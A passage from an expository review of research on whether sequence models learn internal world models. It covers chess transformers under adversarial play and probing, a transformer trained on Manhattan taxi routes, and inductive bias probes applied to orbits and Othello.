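The model also represented the players' skill, which is useful for predicting their moves. A linear probe could tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, with 90.5% accuracy. The probe classified games that started with 20 random moves as games between weak players, and the model played badly in them, winning 16.7% of the time. Adding a direction for high skill to the model's activations raised its win rate in these games to 43.2%.

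### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, came to a much more negative conclusion. They asked whether a chess model is *sound*, meaning that it never breaks the rules in any legal game. Let s be a list of legal moves, W(s) the set of legal next moves and m(s) the move the model chooses. The model is sound if

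m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every s after which the game can continue. The definition doesn't require the model to be able to produce every legal move, which in general no model can learn from examples. It is still very demanding, because one illegal move in one obscure position is enough to fail.

Average performance cannot establish soundness, and there are too many legal games to check them all, so Balogh and Jelasity built an adversary that plays white against the model. At each turn, it tries every legal move and plays the one after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The adversary never breaks the rules, so any illegal move is the model's error. Wrongly predicting that the game is over also counts as an error.

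They trained 24 models on six sets of games, three of random legal moves and three of games played by people or strong programs. For each set, they trained one model in the usual way, to predict the next token, and another to give equal probability to all legal options. They also trained a second version of each model with an added linear probe, which rewarded the network for making the board readable. They ran each attack from 1,000 openings taken from the model's own training data. The table shows the attack variant that maximizes the total probability of all illegal replies. It leaves out the versions with added probes, whose results differed by less than seven points.

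| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games (next-token model) | Attack success, next-token training | Attack success, training on all legal options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million with Stockfish | 99.77% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
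| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

None of the models was sound. A model that was right 99.86% of the time in ordinary games almost always made an illegal move when an opponent tried to induce one. Simpler opponents were much less effective. A player who made random legal moves got the Lichess next-token model to make an illegal move only 10.7% of the time. An attack based on the detour test for taxi routes, which used the moves the model considered least likely, was usually no better than random play.

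The Lichess and Stockfish models look much less vulnerable to attack than the rest, but only in positions like those in their training data. When Balogh and Jelasity began games with random moves instead of openings from that data, the original attack's success rate against the Lichess next-token model rose from about 39% to 67% after ten moves per player and 86% after thirty. A model of good chess gives most of its probability to a few sensible moves, which tends to keep the game in positions similar to those it was trained on.

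The high figures in the last column need careful interpretation because many models trained on all legal options became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in the training data. This is a real failure, since the rules of chess don't change after move 150, and it suggests that these models don't rely on a representation of the board that is independent of game length. But models trained on good play may finish more of their games before reaching that point. On the largest set of random games, the model trained on all legal options lasted longer against the original attack, averaging 81 moves compared with 52.

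### Does the decoded board affect the next move?

Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that in most of their models the decoded board has no causal role in predicting the next move. They had four reasons:

- An adversary that chose moves to make the *probe* as wrong as possible was good at misleading the probe but poor at provoking illegal moves.
- Training the network to make its board readable gave nearly perfect probes for the larger sets of games, but hardly improved soundness.
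- They calculated which small changes in the activations would most affect the probe's error, and which would most affect the error in the next token. The two directions were almost at right angles.
- When the adversary that targeted the probe did provoke an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the decoded board too. For models trained on the three largest sets of games, the decoded board would have allowed it in only 2% to 19% of cases.

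This seems to contradict Karvonen, who changed the board and saw the moves change with it. The two studies differ in several ways, however.

| | Karvonen | Balogh and Jelasity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | All layers, with the best probes at 6 of 8 and 12 of 16 | The last of 12 |
| Labels | Mine and yours, with separate probes for each side | White and black, with one probe for both sides |
| Test of use | Subtract a piece from the activations | Mislead the probe through legal moves, and compare gradients |

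Which layer is edited probably matters most. Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the eight-layer model. After edits to the fifth layer, 85.5% of moves were legal on the changed board, but after edits to the eighth only 42.5% were, hardly more than the 41.0% without any edit. Hazineh and colleagues found the same in Othello. If Balogh and Jelasity's models are similar, the board in their last layer is left over from a calculation that is already finished. Editing that board would not change the model's move, but this would not show that the board played no part in choosing it.

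The same point explains why the directions that encode the board are at right angles to those that encode the chosen move. The last layer can store the two separately even if an earlier layer derived the move from the board. Training a probe on the last layer might also do little to improve the representation of the board in the middle layers, where the model would use it.

The choice of labels probably matters less in chess than in Othello. Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate probe for the Lichess next-token model, and it classified 97% of squares correctly even though it used white and black as labels. Its accuracy was only 92% when they discounted correctly identified empty squares. They never edited the activations. Choosing a different legal move changes the real board as well as the decoded one, so it can't isolate the effect of the decoded board as Karvonen's edits do.

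Their results therefore support a narrower claim, that the board representation in the *last* layer has little influence on the next move. But the last item on their list is still troubling, because in most of those cases the network contained enough information about the board to rule out the illegal move and made it anyway. Karvonen's edits show that the board representation influences the moves, while Balogh and Jelasity's attacks show that it doesn't fully control them. Both can be true of one network if local rules and shortcuts also contribute to the output and sometimes override the board representation.

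Researchers could combine the two methods to find out why a model makes an illegal move. They could stop a game just before the illegal move and read the board from the model's middle layers. If that board is wrong, they could edit it to match the real one and check whether the model then makes a legal move. If the board is right, the error must come from the later steps that turn a board into a move.

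### Look-ahead in Leela

Some chess networks also represent future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, without the program's usual search. This network receives the board as input, so the board isn't learned. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not, and looked for signs of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. When they replaced the activations on the square where that move would end with activations from a slightly altered position, the probability of the correct first move dropped sharply. The average drop was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Other squares mattered much less. A simple probe could identify the second move with 92% accuracy, and one attention head carried information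 from its square back to the square of the first move. These puzzles were selected to require look-ahead, so the result doesn't show how often the network relies on it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that look-ahead can extend to seven moves, but depends strongly on the position. Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move played. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers favoured the winning move and the final output did not, although the signs of look-ahead were still present. The later layers had shifted towards safer moves, and when they steered the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

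## The street map inside a Manhattan taxi model

The two chess studies that disagreed about the decoded board examined different networks, but a similar dispute concerns a single network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. One group of researchers tested the network's behaviour and concluded that its street map was incoherent. Two years later, another group examined its activations and found an accurate map.

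### Learning a city from lists of turns

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences built from records of New York taxi rides. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. Each sequence contained a ride's origin and destination, then moves such as "N" or "SW", then an end marker. The transformers learned to predict the next item in a sequence. The sequences did not give the locations of intersections or list which ones were connected.

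The researchers made three sets of rides and trained a model on each:

- Shortest routes: 2.9 million rides along the shortest path between a real pickup and drop-off.
- Noisy shortest routes: 31 million rides along paths that would be shortest if traffic had lengthened some streets at random.
- Random walks: 91 million rides that turn at random at every intersection. The destination is simply the place where the walk stopped.

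All three models did well by the usual standards. They produced legal routes for 96% to 99% of new origin-destination pairs, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path 97% of the time. A linear probe also read the taxi's current intersection from each model's last layer with at least 91% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

### Two routes to the same corner

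Vafa and colleagues wanted a stricter standard. They described the city as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite list of states together with a fixed rule for the state that each symbol leads to. Here a state is a pair, the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are nearly 21 million of them. The destination has to be included because the end marker is legal only there. A model recovers the automaton if

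L_m(s) = L_W(q)

for every state q and every ride s that leads to q. L_W(q) is the set of all legal continuations from that state. L_m(s) is the set of continuations that the model would generate after the ride s, which in practice means those in which it gives every move a probability above 1%.

A model meets this definition only if, after every possible ride, it is exactly right about which moves can come next. A model whose next moves are nearly perfect has not necessarily come close to recovering the map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four, with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which two players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

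The program succeeds because many different boards allow the same next move, and the moves they allow differ only much later. The Myhill–Nerode theorem shows that for any two truly different states, some continuation is valid from one but not the other, though it may be long. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea.

The *compression* test uses two routes that end in the same state. Suppose a taxi can reach a corner by going east and then north, or north and then east, with the same destination either way. Any continuation that is legal after one route is then legal after the other. Suppose the model generates "north, north, west, end" after the first route. The researchers then give it the second route and check the probability it assigns to each item in that continuation. If it gives 40% to each "north" but only 0.4% to "west", it has rejected a move that it accepted after the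 first route. They sample 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and the pair fails if the model rejects a move in any of them.

The *distinction* test compares two different states. Suppose two corners allow the same next moves, north or east, but "north, west" is possible only from the first. Telling these corners apart takes a sequence of at least two moves. Distinction recall is the share of such sequences that the model accepts from the first corner and rejects from the second. Distinction precision is the share of the differences the model predicts between the corners that are real.

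| Training rides | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1.00 on every measure. The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly but failed to treat identical states alike in half the cases. Its compression score depends heavily on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 1% to one in a million raised compression to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the model accepted too many sequences.

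### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They had the model generate rides between 6,400 sampled pairs of intersections, then ran a program that rebuilt the streets from those rides. The program kept every intersection in its real place and used real streets wherever it could. When a ride included an impossible move, the program added the false street that made the largest number of the following moves legal.

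The map rebuilt from the random-walk model's rides was a tangle. Some streets labelled "northwest" ran east, and others passed over their neighbours like flyovers. As a control, the researchers randomly relabelled moves in correct rides, at the same error rate as the model. The map rebuilt from those rides looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the model did not simply have a good map and make occasional mistakes.

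The last test introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's move with another legal one. In the harder version, they chose the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability. They always made sure the destination was still reachable.

| Training rides | No detours | 1% of moves replaced | 75% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 0% |
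| Noisy shortest routes | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Public accounts tended not to distinguish between the three models. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes accuracy falling from nearly 100% to 67% after 1% of streets were closed. That drop matches the models trained on shortest and noisy shortest routes, but the random-walk model's accuracy hardly fell until detours were very frequent. The second group of researchers examined the internals of the random-walk model.

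### Finding the taxi inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, began by asking how the random-walk model represents an intersection. The model has 48 layers and keeps 1,600 activations for each item in a ride. For every intersection v, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average:

u_v = (mean activations at v) − (mean activations overall)

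Averaging the activations at each intersection gives it a characteristic pattern. On a new ride, the method locates the taxi by finding the intersection whose average is closest to the current activations. At layer 18, it was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections, and on 78% of visits for the worst one.

To test whether the model uses these patterns, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. Once the taxi had arrived at X, they edited the activations h at layer 11:

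h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

The edit succeeded if the model's next move was the one that leads from T to the destination. Beckmann and colleagues could test 4,202 intersections, and for 94.0% of them the edit succeeded in more than half of the scenes. In a set of 200 scenes, the model made that move in 93.0% with the edit, 0% without it, and 8.0% when they used the patterns of random intersections. They conclude that the model exploits the correspondence between its activations and the city, as Shea's account of representation requires.

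The model carries forward a running estimate of the taxi's position instead of recalculating it from the whole list of moves. When the researchers erased the position patterns from earlier points in rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept only the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7%. Erasing the record of the moves themselves made almost no difference.

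### Streets and a compass

A set of intersections isn't a street map until something connects them. Beckmann and colleagues tested the connections in two ways.

In the first test, the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern into an otherwise averaged ride, gave the model a legal move, and measured which of the 4,516 patterns grew most. The correct next intersection's pattern grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. In the second test, they trained one linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict the pattern of the intersection the move would lead to. On intersections not used in training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, including for moves the taxi didn't take.

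The first test has the lower score but is better evidence, because the network itself has to compute the next position, whereas a probe might do some of that computation. The patterns encode latitude and longitude almost perfectly, so a probe for "north" could partly succeed by learning to shift every location up a block. But the insertion test gives erratic results on other networks. In a smaller model that the researchers followed through training, the share of streets with the right answer in the top five fell from 59% to 32%, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. They think the averaged ride is too artificial for a network that has come to rely on several past positions, and they treat success on the test as good evidence of streets but failure as inconclusive.

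The large random-walk model passes both tests, so it has a world model in the stronger sense, at least for single moves. The Othello studies could only show that a network represented the effects of moves already made.

The map encodes which moves are legal but not which one to choose. The model chooses among them using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted moments in many rides into 16 groups by the bearing from the taxi to its destination, averaged the activations in each group, and combined the averages into two axes. The position of the current activations along those axes gives an angle, which differed from the true bearing by a median of 18.1 degrees.

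Setting the compass to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel in that direction. Removing the compass cut the share of 18- to 32-move trips that reached their destination from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. Removing a random pair of axes had no such effect.

### How overlapping patterns cause illegal moves

If the map is this good, the impossible streets need another explanation, and Beckmann and colleagues trace them to superposition. The model has 4,516 intersection patterns but only 1,600 activations to represent them, and most of the variation among the patterns lies in just 244 dimensions. Many patterns therefore overlap. The average angle between a pattern and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, whereas unrelated patterns would be about 90 degrees apart.

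A simplified calculation shows why overlap is dangerous. Let w be the strength of the signal for the taxi's true intersection, and let c be the cosine of the angle between that intersection's pattern and the pattern of a wrong one. The wrong pattern picks up part of the true signal, c × w, plus whatever noise n happens to point its way. It becomes the stronger of the two if

c × w + n > w, or n > (1 − c) × w

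With a signal of 400, noise must exceed 140 for a close lookalike (c = 0.65) to beat the right pattern, and 360 for a dissimilar one (c = 0.1). Halving the signal to 200 halves these thresholds to 70 and 180. As the signal weakens, close lookalikes therefore start to win first, and eventually so do patterns that have little in common with the right one.

The rides that Vafa and colleagues used to rebuild the map weaken the model's position signal. Their origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Since the model imitates random walks, it is often still far from its destination after many moves. Beckmann and colleagues looked at the states in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go. These made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test rides, but they accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an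 illegal move. The position signal drops sharply in these states, and noise grows with the length of the ride.

Overlap explains some failures better than others. In 25% of illegal moves, the strongest pattern was that of a partly similar intersection. In another 24%, the right pattern was still strongest, but wrong ones influenced the move. In 29%, the strongest pattern had almost nothing in common with the true one, which the researchers describe as a breakdown of the position code beyond ordinary superposition. A further 16% occurred while activations that promote giving up were also present. All four groups had a poor signal-to-noise ratio, and removing the noise reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the group.

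### Why lookalikes usually do little harm

The model usually recovers from such a slip without making an illegal move, because intersections with the same legal next moves tend to have similar patterns. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal next moves. For 91% of intersections, the pattern was more similar to the average of its own group than to the average of any other group. They call this affordance packing, after the psychological term for the actions a place allows.

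Suppose the taxi is at a corner where it can go north or east, and noise makes another corner's pattern stronger. If that corner also allows north and east, the next move will still be legal, and the model can then use its record of earlier positions to recover the correct location. When the network recovered from such an error, the true and mistaken intersections typically had the same legal moves. When a partly similar pattern led to an illegal move, they typically shared only a third of their legal moves.

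*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same tendency in other sequence models and treated it as a failing. Models retrained to output whole Othello boards often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right, as if they had recovered only enough of the board to predict the next move. Both interpretations can be correct. Confusing two corners with the same exits is harmless if someone checks only whether the next turn exists, but it matters a great deal if they ask the model how far the taxi is from the river.

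In the smaller model that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the grouping appeared early, before the model could tell individual intersections apart, so it did not necessarily arise as a protection. Grouping intersections by their exits helps a network predict legal moves, and the network may keep that arrangement as it learns to tell them apart.

### Giving the model its position

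If the model has a good map but fails to track its position on it, supplying the correct position should help. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern of the true intersection to layer 11 after every move and repeated all three behavioural tests.

| Test | Original model | Position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Test rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
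| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

Every score rose, which supports their explanation, but the gains varied. Reinforcement prevented about two thirds of the illegal moves in the ordinary test rides, a third of the compression failures and a quarter of the detour failures. Some failures may remain because the edit used one layer and one fixed strength. Some detour rides also end because the model stops in the wrong place, which a stronger position signal might not fix. Losing its place is therefore an established cause of the model's detour failures, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

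### Models that never formed a good map

The accurate map is in the model trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues got very different results when they applied the same methods to the other two models that Vafa and colleagues had trained. They also examined two smaller models from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. The second model learned to predict its own next activations as well as the next move.

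| Model | Intersections decoded at 90% or better | Teleportation works in over half of scenes | Streets (probe) | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller, also predicts activations | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

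The original verdict still holds for the first two models. They were excellent at producing short routes but had at best a poor map of the city. Their goal compass, however, was nearly as accurate as the random-walk model's. A rough direction to the destination and patterns learned from common routes seem to be enough for ordinary trips, but the first detour takes such a model somewhere those patterns don't cover.

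This difference probably comes from the content of the rides, since the amount of training can't explain it. The noisy-route model had the same design as the large random-walk model and processed more training data in total, 8.4 billion items compared with 4.7 billion. On a shortest route, the destination and the last few turns are usually enough to predict the next turn. On a random walk, any legal exit may come next, so the best prediction gives each exit a nearly equal probability. A model can make that prediction only by identifying which exits the current corner has.

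The figures of 12.7% and 17.1% depend on how one reads the activations. In a separate test on the shortest-route model, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged patterns. The activations therefore contain information about the current intersection, as Vafa and colleagues' own probes had suggested. But steering with the probe succeeded in only 20.5% of cases, while steering with the patterns succeeded in 35.5%. In these models, position is fairly easy to read but has little influence on what the model does, so anyone relying on probes alone would have concluded that all three contain a map.

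Other evidence points to the training data too. Vafa and colleagues ran their compression test on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98, and the version trained on tournament games scored 0.00. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared models on small grids with new place names in every example, so a model had to build its map during the task and could not store it in its weights. A model trained on random walks developed coordinates for each place by its middle layers and did not need the list of earlier moves from then on. Models trained to produce shortest paths relied on the list in every layer. The late layers of the random-walk model also grouped places by the moves available there, as in the taxi model. The two kinds of model had different tasks as well as different data, so the comparison doesn't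 fully isolate the effect of the data. But further training on random walks improved a shortest-path model's results on unfamiliar grids without changing its method, which suggests that a method learned early in training can persist.

The training target has a smaller effect. Teoh and colleagues found that predicting activations raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and produced a cleaner rebuilt map. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the two models, the score rose only from 0.523 to 0.556. Some changes to the target may do harm. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training it to also predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that appeared in neither route, because C and D both lead to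 E.

### What the behavioural tests still measure

The detour test ranks the models well. The three models with a good map usually complete the harder version, and the other two almost never do. The test also measures whether the taxi arrives, which is what a passenger would care about. The random-walk model makes an illegal move on a quarter of heavily disrupted rides, regardless of what its activations contain.

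The compression test is harder to defend as a measure of the map. A failed pair is supposed to show that the model doesn't represent the two routes as ending in the same place. But Beckmann and colleagues could decode the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they checked, including the 94 that failed. They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score was 0.983 when the destination was up to four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away. In nearly all of these cases, the model represented the taxi's location correctly at the start but lost track of it during the long rides that followed.

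The scoring rule amplifies such errors. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain 2,550 predictions, and the pair passes only if every one is above the cut-off. If errors were independent, a model that went wrong on just 3 moves in 10,000 would fail more than half of its pairs. A high score can also mislead. Very early in training, the smaller random-walk model scored 0.404 while fewer than 2% of its test rides stayed on real streets. It scored that high because it made the same wrong predictions after both routes. The distinction scores of 0.99 and 1.00 look right in hindsight, and were already evidence that the random-walk model could distinguish one corner from another.

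The rebuilt map accurately records the model's errors, but it is weak evidence about what causes them. The control with random relabelling ruled out one explanation, that the model occasionally writes down the wrong move. A model that loses track of its position would make a different kind of error. Its next few moves might all be legal from the corner where it mistakenly places the taxi, and the program that rebuilds the map, which looks for the false street that makes the most of those moves legal, could easily draw one across several blocks. A better control would take correct rides and occasionally shift the taxi to a lookalike corner. If the map rebuilt from those rides were just as tangled, the tangle would not be evidence against a map inside the model.

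### Does a map that fails under stress count?

By Vafa and colleagues' definition, the taxi model does not contain a world model, because it would have to accept exactly the right moves after every possible ride. None of the chess models met a similar standard when an adversary chose the moves. Vafa and colleagues' definition suits their original question, which was whether a model trained on rides could replace a street map. It still can't. Beckmann and colleagues recovered most of the streets from the activations, but they first needed the real map to sort the activations by intersection.

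The definition is too strict for the question of what the network contains. A person who gets lost in fog still has a correct map in their pocket. The analogy fits the network fairly well, since its knowledge of the streets is in fixed weights and only its estimate of the taxi's position changes during a ride. That estimate is also better than one might expect from the failures. Beckmann and colleagues could decode the taxi's current intersection with 99% accuracy even in the test rides that produced the impossible streets. So the random-walk model has a street map but tracks the taxi's position on it unreliably. A map is of little use without a position on it, though, so anyone who reports the map should also report the conditions in which the model loses track of the taxi.

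Beckmann and colleagues propose that researchers stop asking whether a network *has* a world model and instead study its "world modeling", the set of abilities with which it represents its surroundings, keeps track of its situation and uses both to act. Their training record supports this proposal, because the yes-or-no question would have had no sensible answer for much of training. After 1,500 updates, the smaller model could name the complete set of legal moves at 87% of intersections, and its compass error had fallen to 25 degrees, but it could reliably identify only 9% of intersections. By the end of training, after 300,000 updates, it could do so for 99.6%.

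Still, the older question distinguishes the random-walk model from the other two, which a list of abilities might not. All three models have a compass and produce legal routes, and a probe can read the taxi's position from each. But only the model trained on random walks has an accurate map that controls where it goes.

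## Predicting planetary orbits without Newton's law of force

If a taxi model has a good street map, it should quickly learn new facts about the streets, such as which corners have a bus stop. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. They retrain a finished network on a few examples of a new task and see how it extrapolates.

Their main case is planetary motion. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

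F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law covers tides and cannonballs. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns something like Newton's law.

### How the inductive bias probe works

A few examples never determine the answers in new cases, so every learner has to favour some ways of extrapolating over others. These preferences are its inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should favour answers that depend only on the state of that world. The inductive bias probe tests for this preference. Unlike the probes discussed so far, it does not read activations.

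The simplest case is an agent on a line with five positions. It starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The test goes like this:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 sequences of moves, each labelled according to where it ends.
3. Have the copy label other sequences.
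4. Repeat this 100 times with new random labels, always starting from the original network.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

Two sequences that end at the same position should always get the same label, and two that end at different positions should get different labels about half the time. The first score measures how well the network respects states, and the second measures how well it distinguishes them. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that labels every sequence 1 would get a perfect first score but a second score of 0.

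A planet's state is continuous, so Vafa and colleagues used labels that were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For any two points xᵢ and xⱼ, they measured how far apart the answers were:

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = average over D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

Here m_D is the copy fine-tuned on the small data set D. They compared these distances with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. If the network extrapolates from the same state, its answers should be close together whenever the oracle's are.

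### Good orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each. The input listed the coordinates of every planet and the sun in turn, at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated the bins as tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

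It did this extremely well, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (an R² above 0.9999). Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from predicting that the planet would not move. But it did poorly on the inductive bias probe. The fine-tuned copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

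The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. The oracle, which looked up the two most similar labelled states, predicted the forces well.

In a larger experiment, the network had to predict the strength of the force in systems with one planet. Its fine-tuning data included 9,000 complete systems and two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. With the correct force law, one labelled point would have been enough to predict the force at every other point in a test system. The masses in a system don't change, so the force at distance r is C/r² for some constant C, and one measurement gives C. If the force is 12 units at a distance of 1, it must be 3 units at a distance of 2. Combined with Newton's laws of motion, the force law would also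 let a model predict paths that are not ellipses, like that of a planet pulled by two stars or a spacecraft firing its engine.

To find out what law the network's answers implied, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the network's answers and called each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
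|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁·m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That goes beyond the evidence, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and were drawn at random from the same test set. The formulas more likely vary because no short formula fits the network's answers well. Under both explanations, the answers do not follow Newton's law.

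One could object that the oracle knew the masses and the network did not. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could hardly infer it from positions. Vafa and colleagues largely answered this objection by training a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses that circle a common centre. The lighter body in each pair has the wider orbit, so a network could infer the ratio of the masses from the positions and their sum from the period. The second network did no better, and symbolic regression gave m₁/eʳ.

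### Lines, boards and new tasks

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on the line and on Othello. On the line, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number grew to five. With five positions, an LSTM scored 0.78 for respecting states and 0.92 for distinguishing them, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Both networks still always predicted legal moves.

On Othello, the networks were worse at distinguishing two boards when both allowed the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on these pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves, and the other four network types showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the networks extrapolate partly from the set of legal moves instead of the full board, the same kind of grouping that keeps the taxi model from making illegal turns.

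The inductive bias probe is useful only if its scores predict something people care about, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three new questions about the Othello board, such as which colour has more discs. Their own numbers are inconsistent with their claim that networks with better scores did better on these tasks. The table compares networks that had learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started from random weights.

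| Network | Respects states | Distinguishes states | Accuracy on "which colour has more discs?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2, random start | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2, trained on Othello | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% |

Training on Othello made the transformer much better at the new task without improving either of its scores. The reported correlations use a single ratio of the two scores, respect/(1 − distinguish), and are given without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy on the three tasks, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. One untrained network with nearly random answers has a very high ratio, which makes the correlations more negative, but they are still negative without it.

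A likely reason is that the probe uses random labels. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, so a network can distinguish them well only by treating them as unrelated. A network that represents the board tile by tile would tend to treat them alike, just as a network with overlapping patterns for gorillas and chimpanzees expects the same of both. This helps it count discs but lowers its score on the probe. So a poor score on Othello is weak evidence that a network has no useful model of the board.

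### Would Kepler have passed?

Predicting an orbit does not require forces. A planet's position on its ellipse at time t is

x = a(cos E − e), y = a·√(1 − e²)·sin E, where E − e·sin E = 2πt/T

Here a is half the length of the ellipse, e is its eccentricity (how elongated it is), T is the period, and E is an angle that tracks the planet's progress. A network that computes a, e, T and the direction of the ellipse from the first part of a trajectory can continue the trajectory indefinitely. The last equation is Kepler's equation, which Vafa and colleagues solved to generate their training orbits.

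A network with this model could still fail their test. The ellipse, the period and the planet's place on the ellipse determine the planet's position and velocity and the star's mass, so Kepler's description distinguishes the same states as Newton's. But the labels were linear functions of Newton's quantities, and velocity is a complicated function of Kepler's, so the network would have to learn the conversion from 100 examples. Othello-GPT raised a similar problem when linear probes failed to find "black" and "white" in a network that represented "mine" and "yours". The orbit result is therefore good evidence that the network does not represent Newton's quantities in a readily usable form, but weaker evidence that it has no model of orbits at all.

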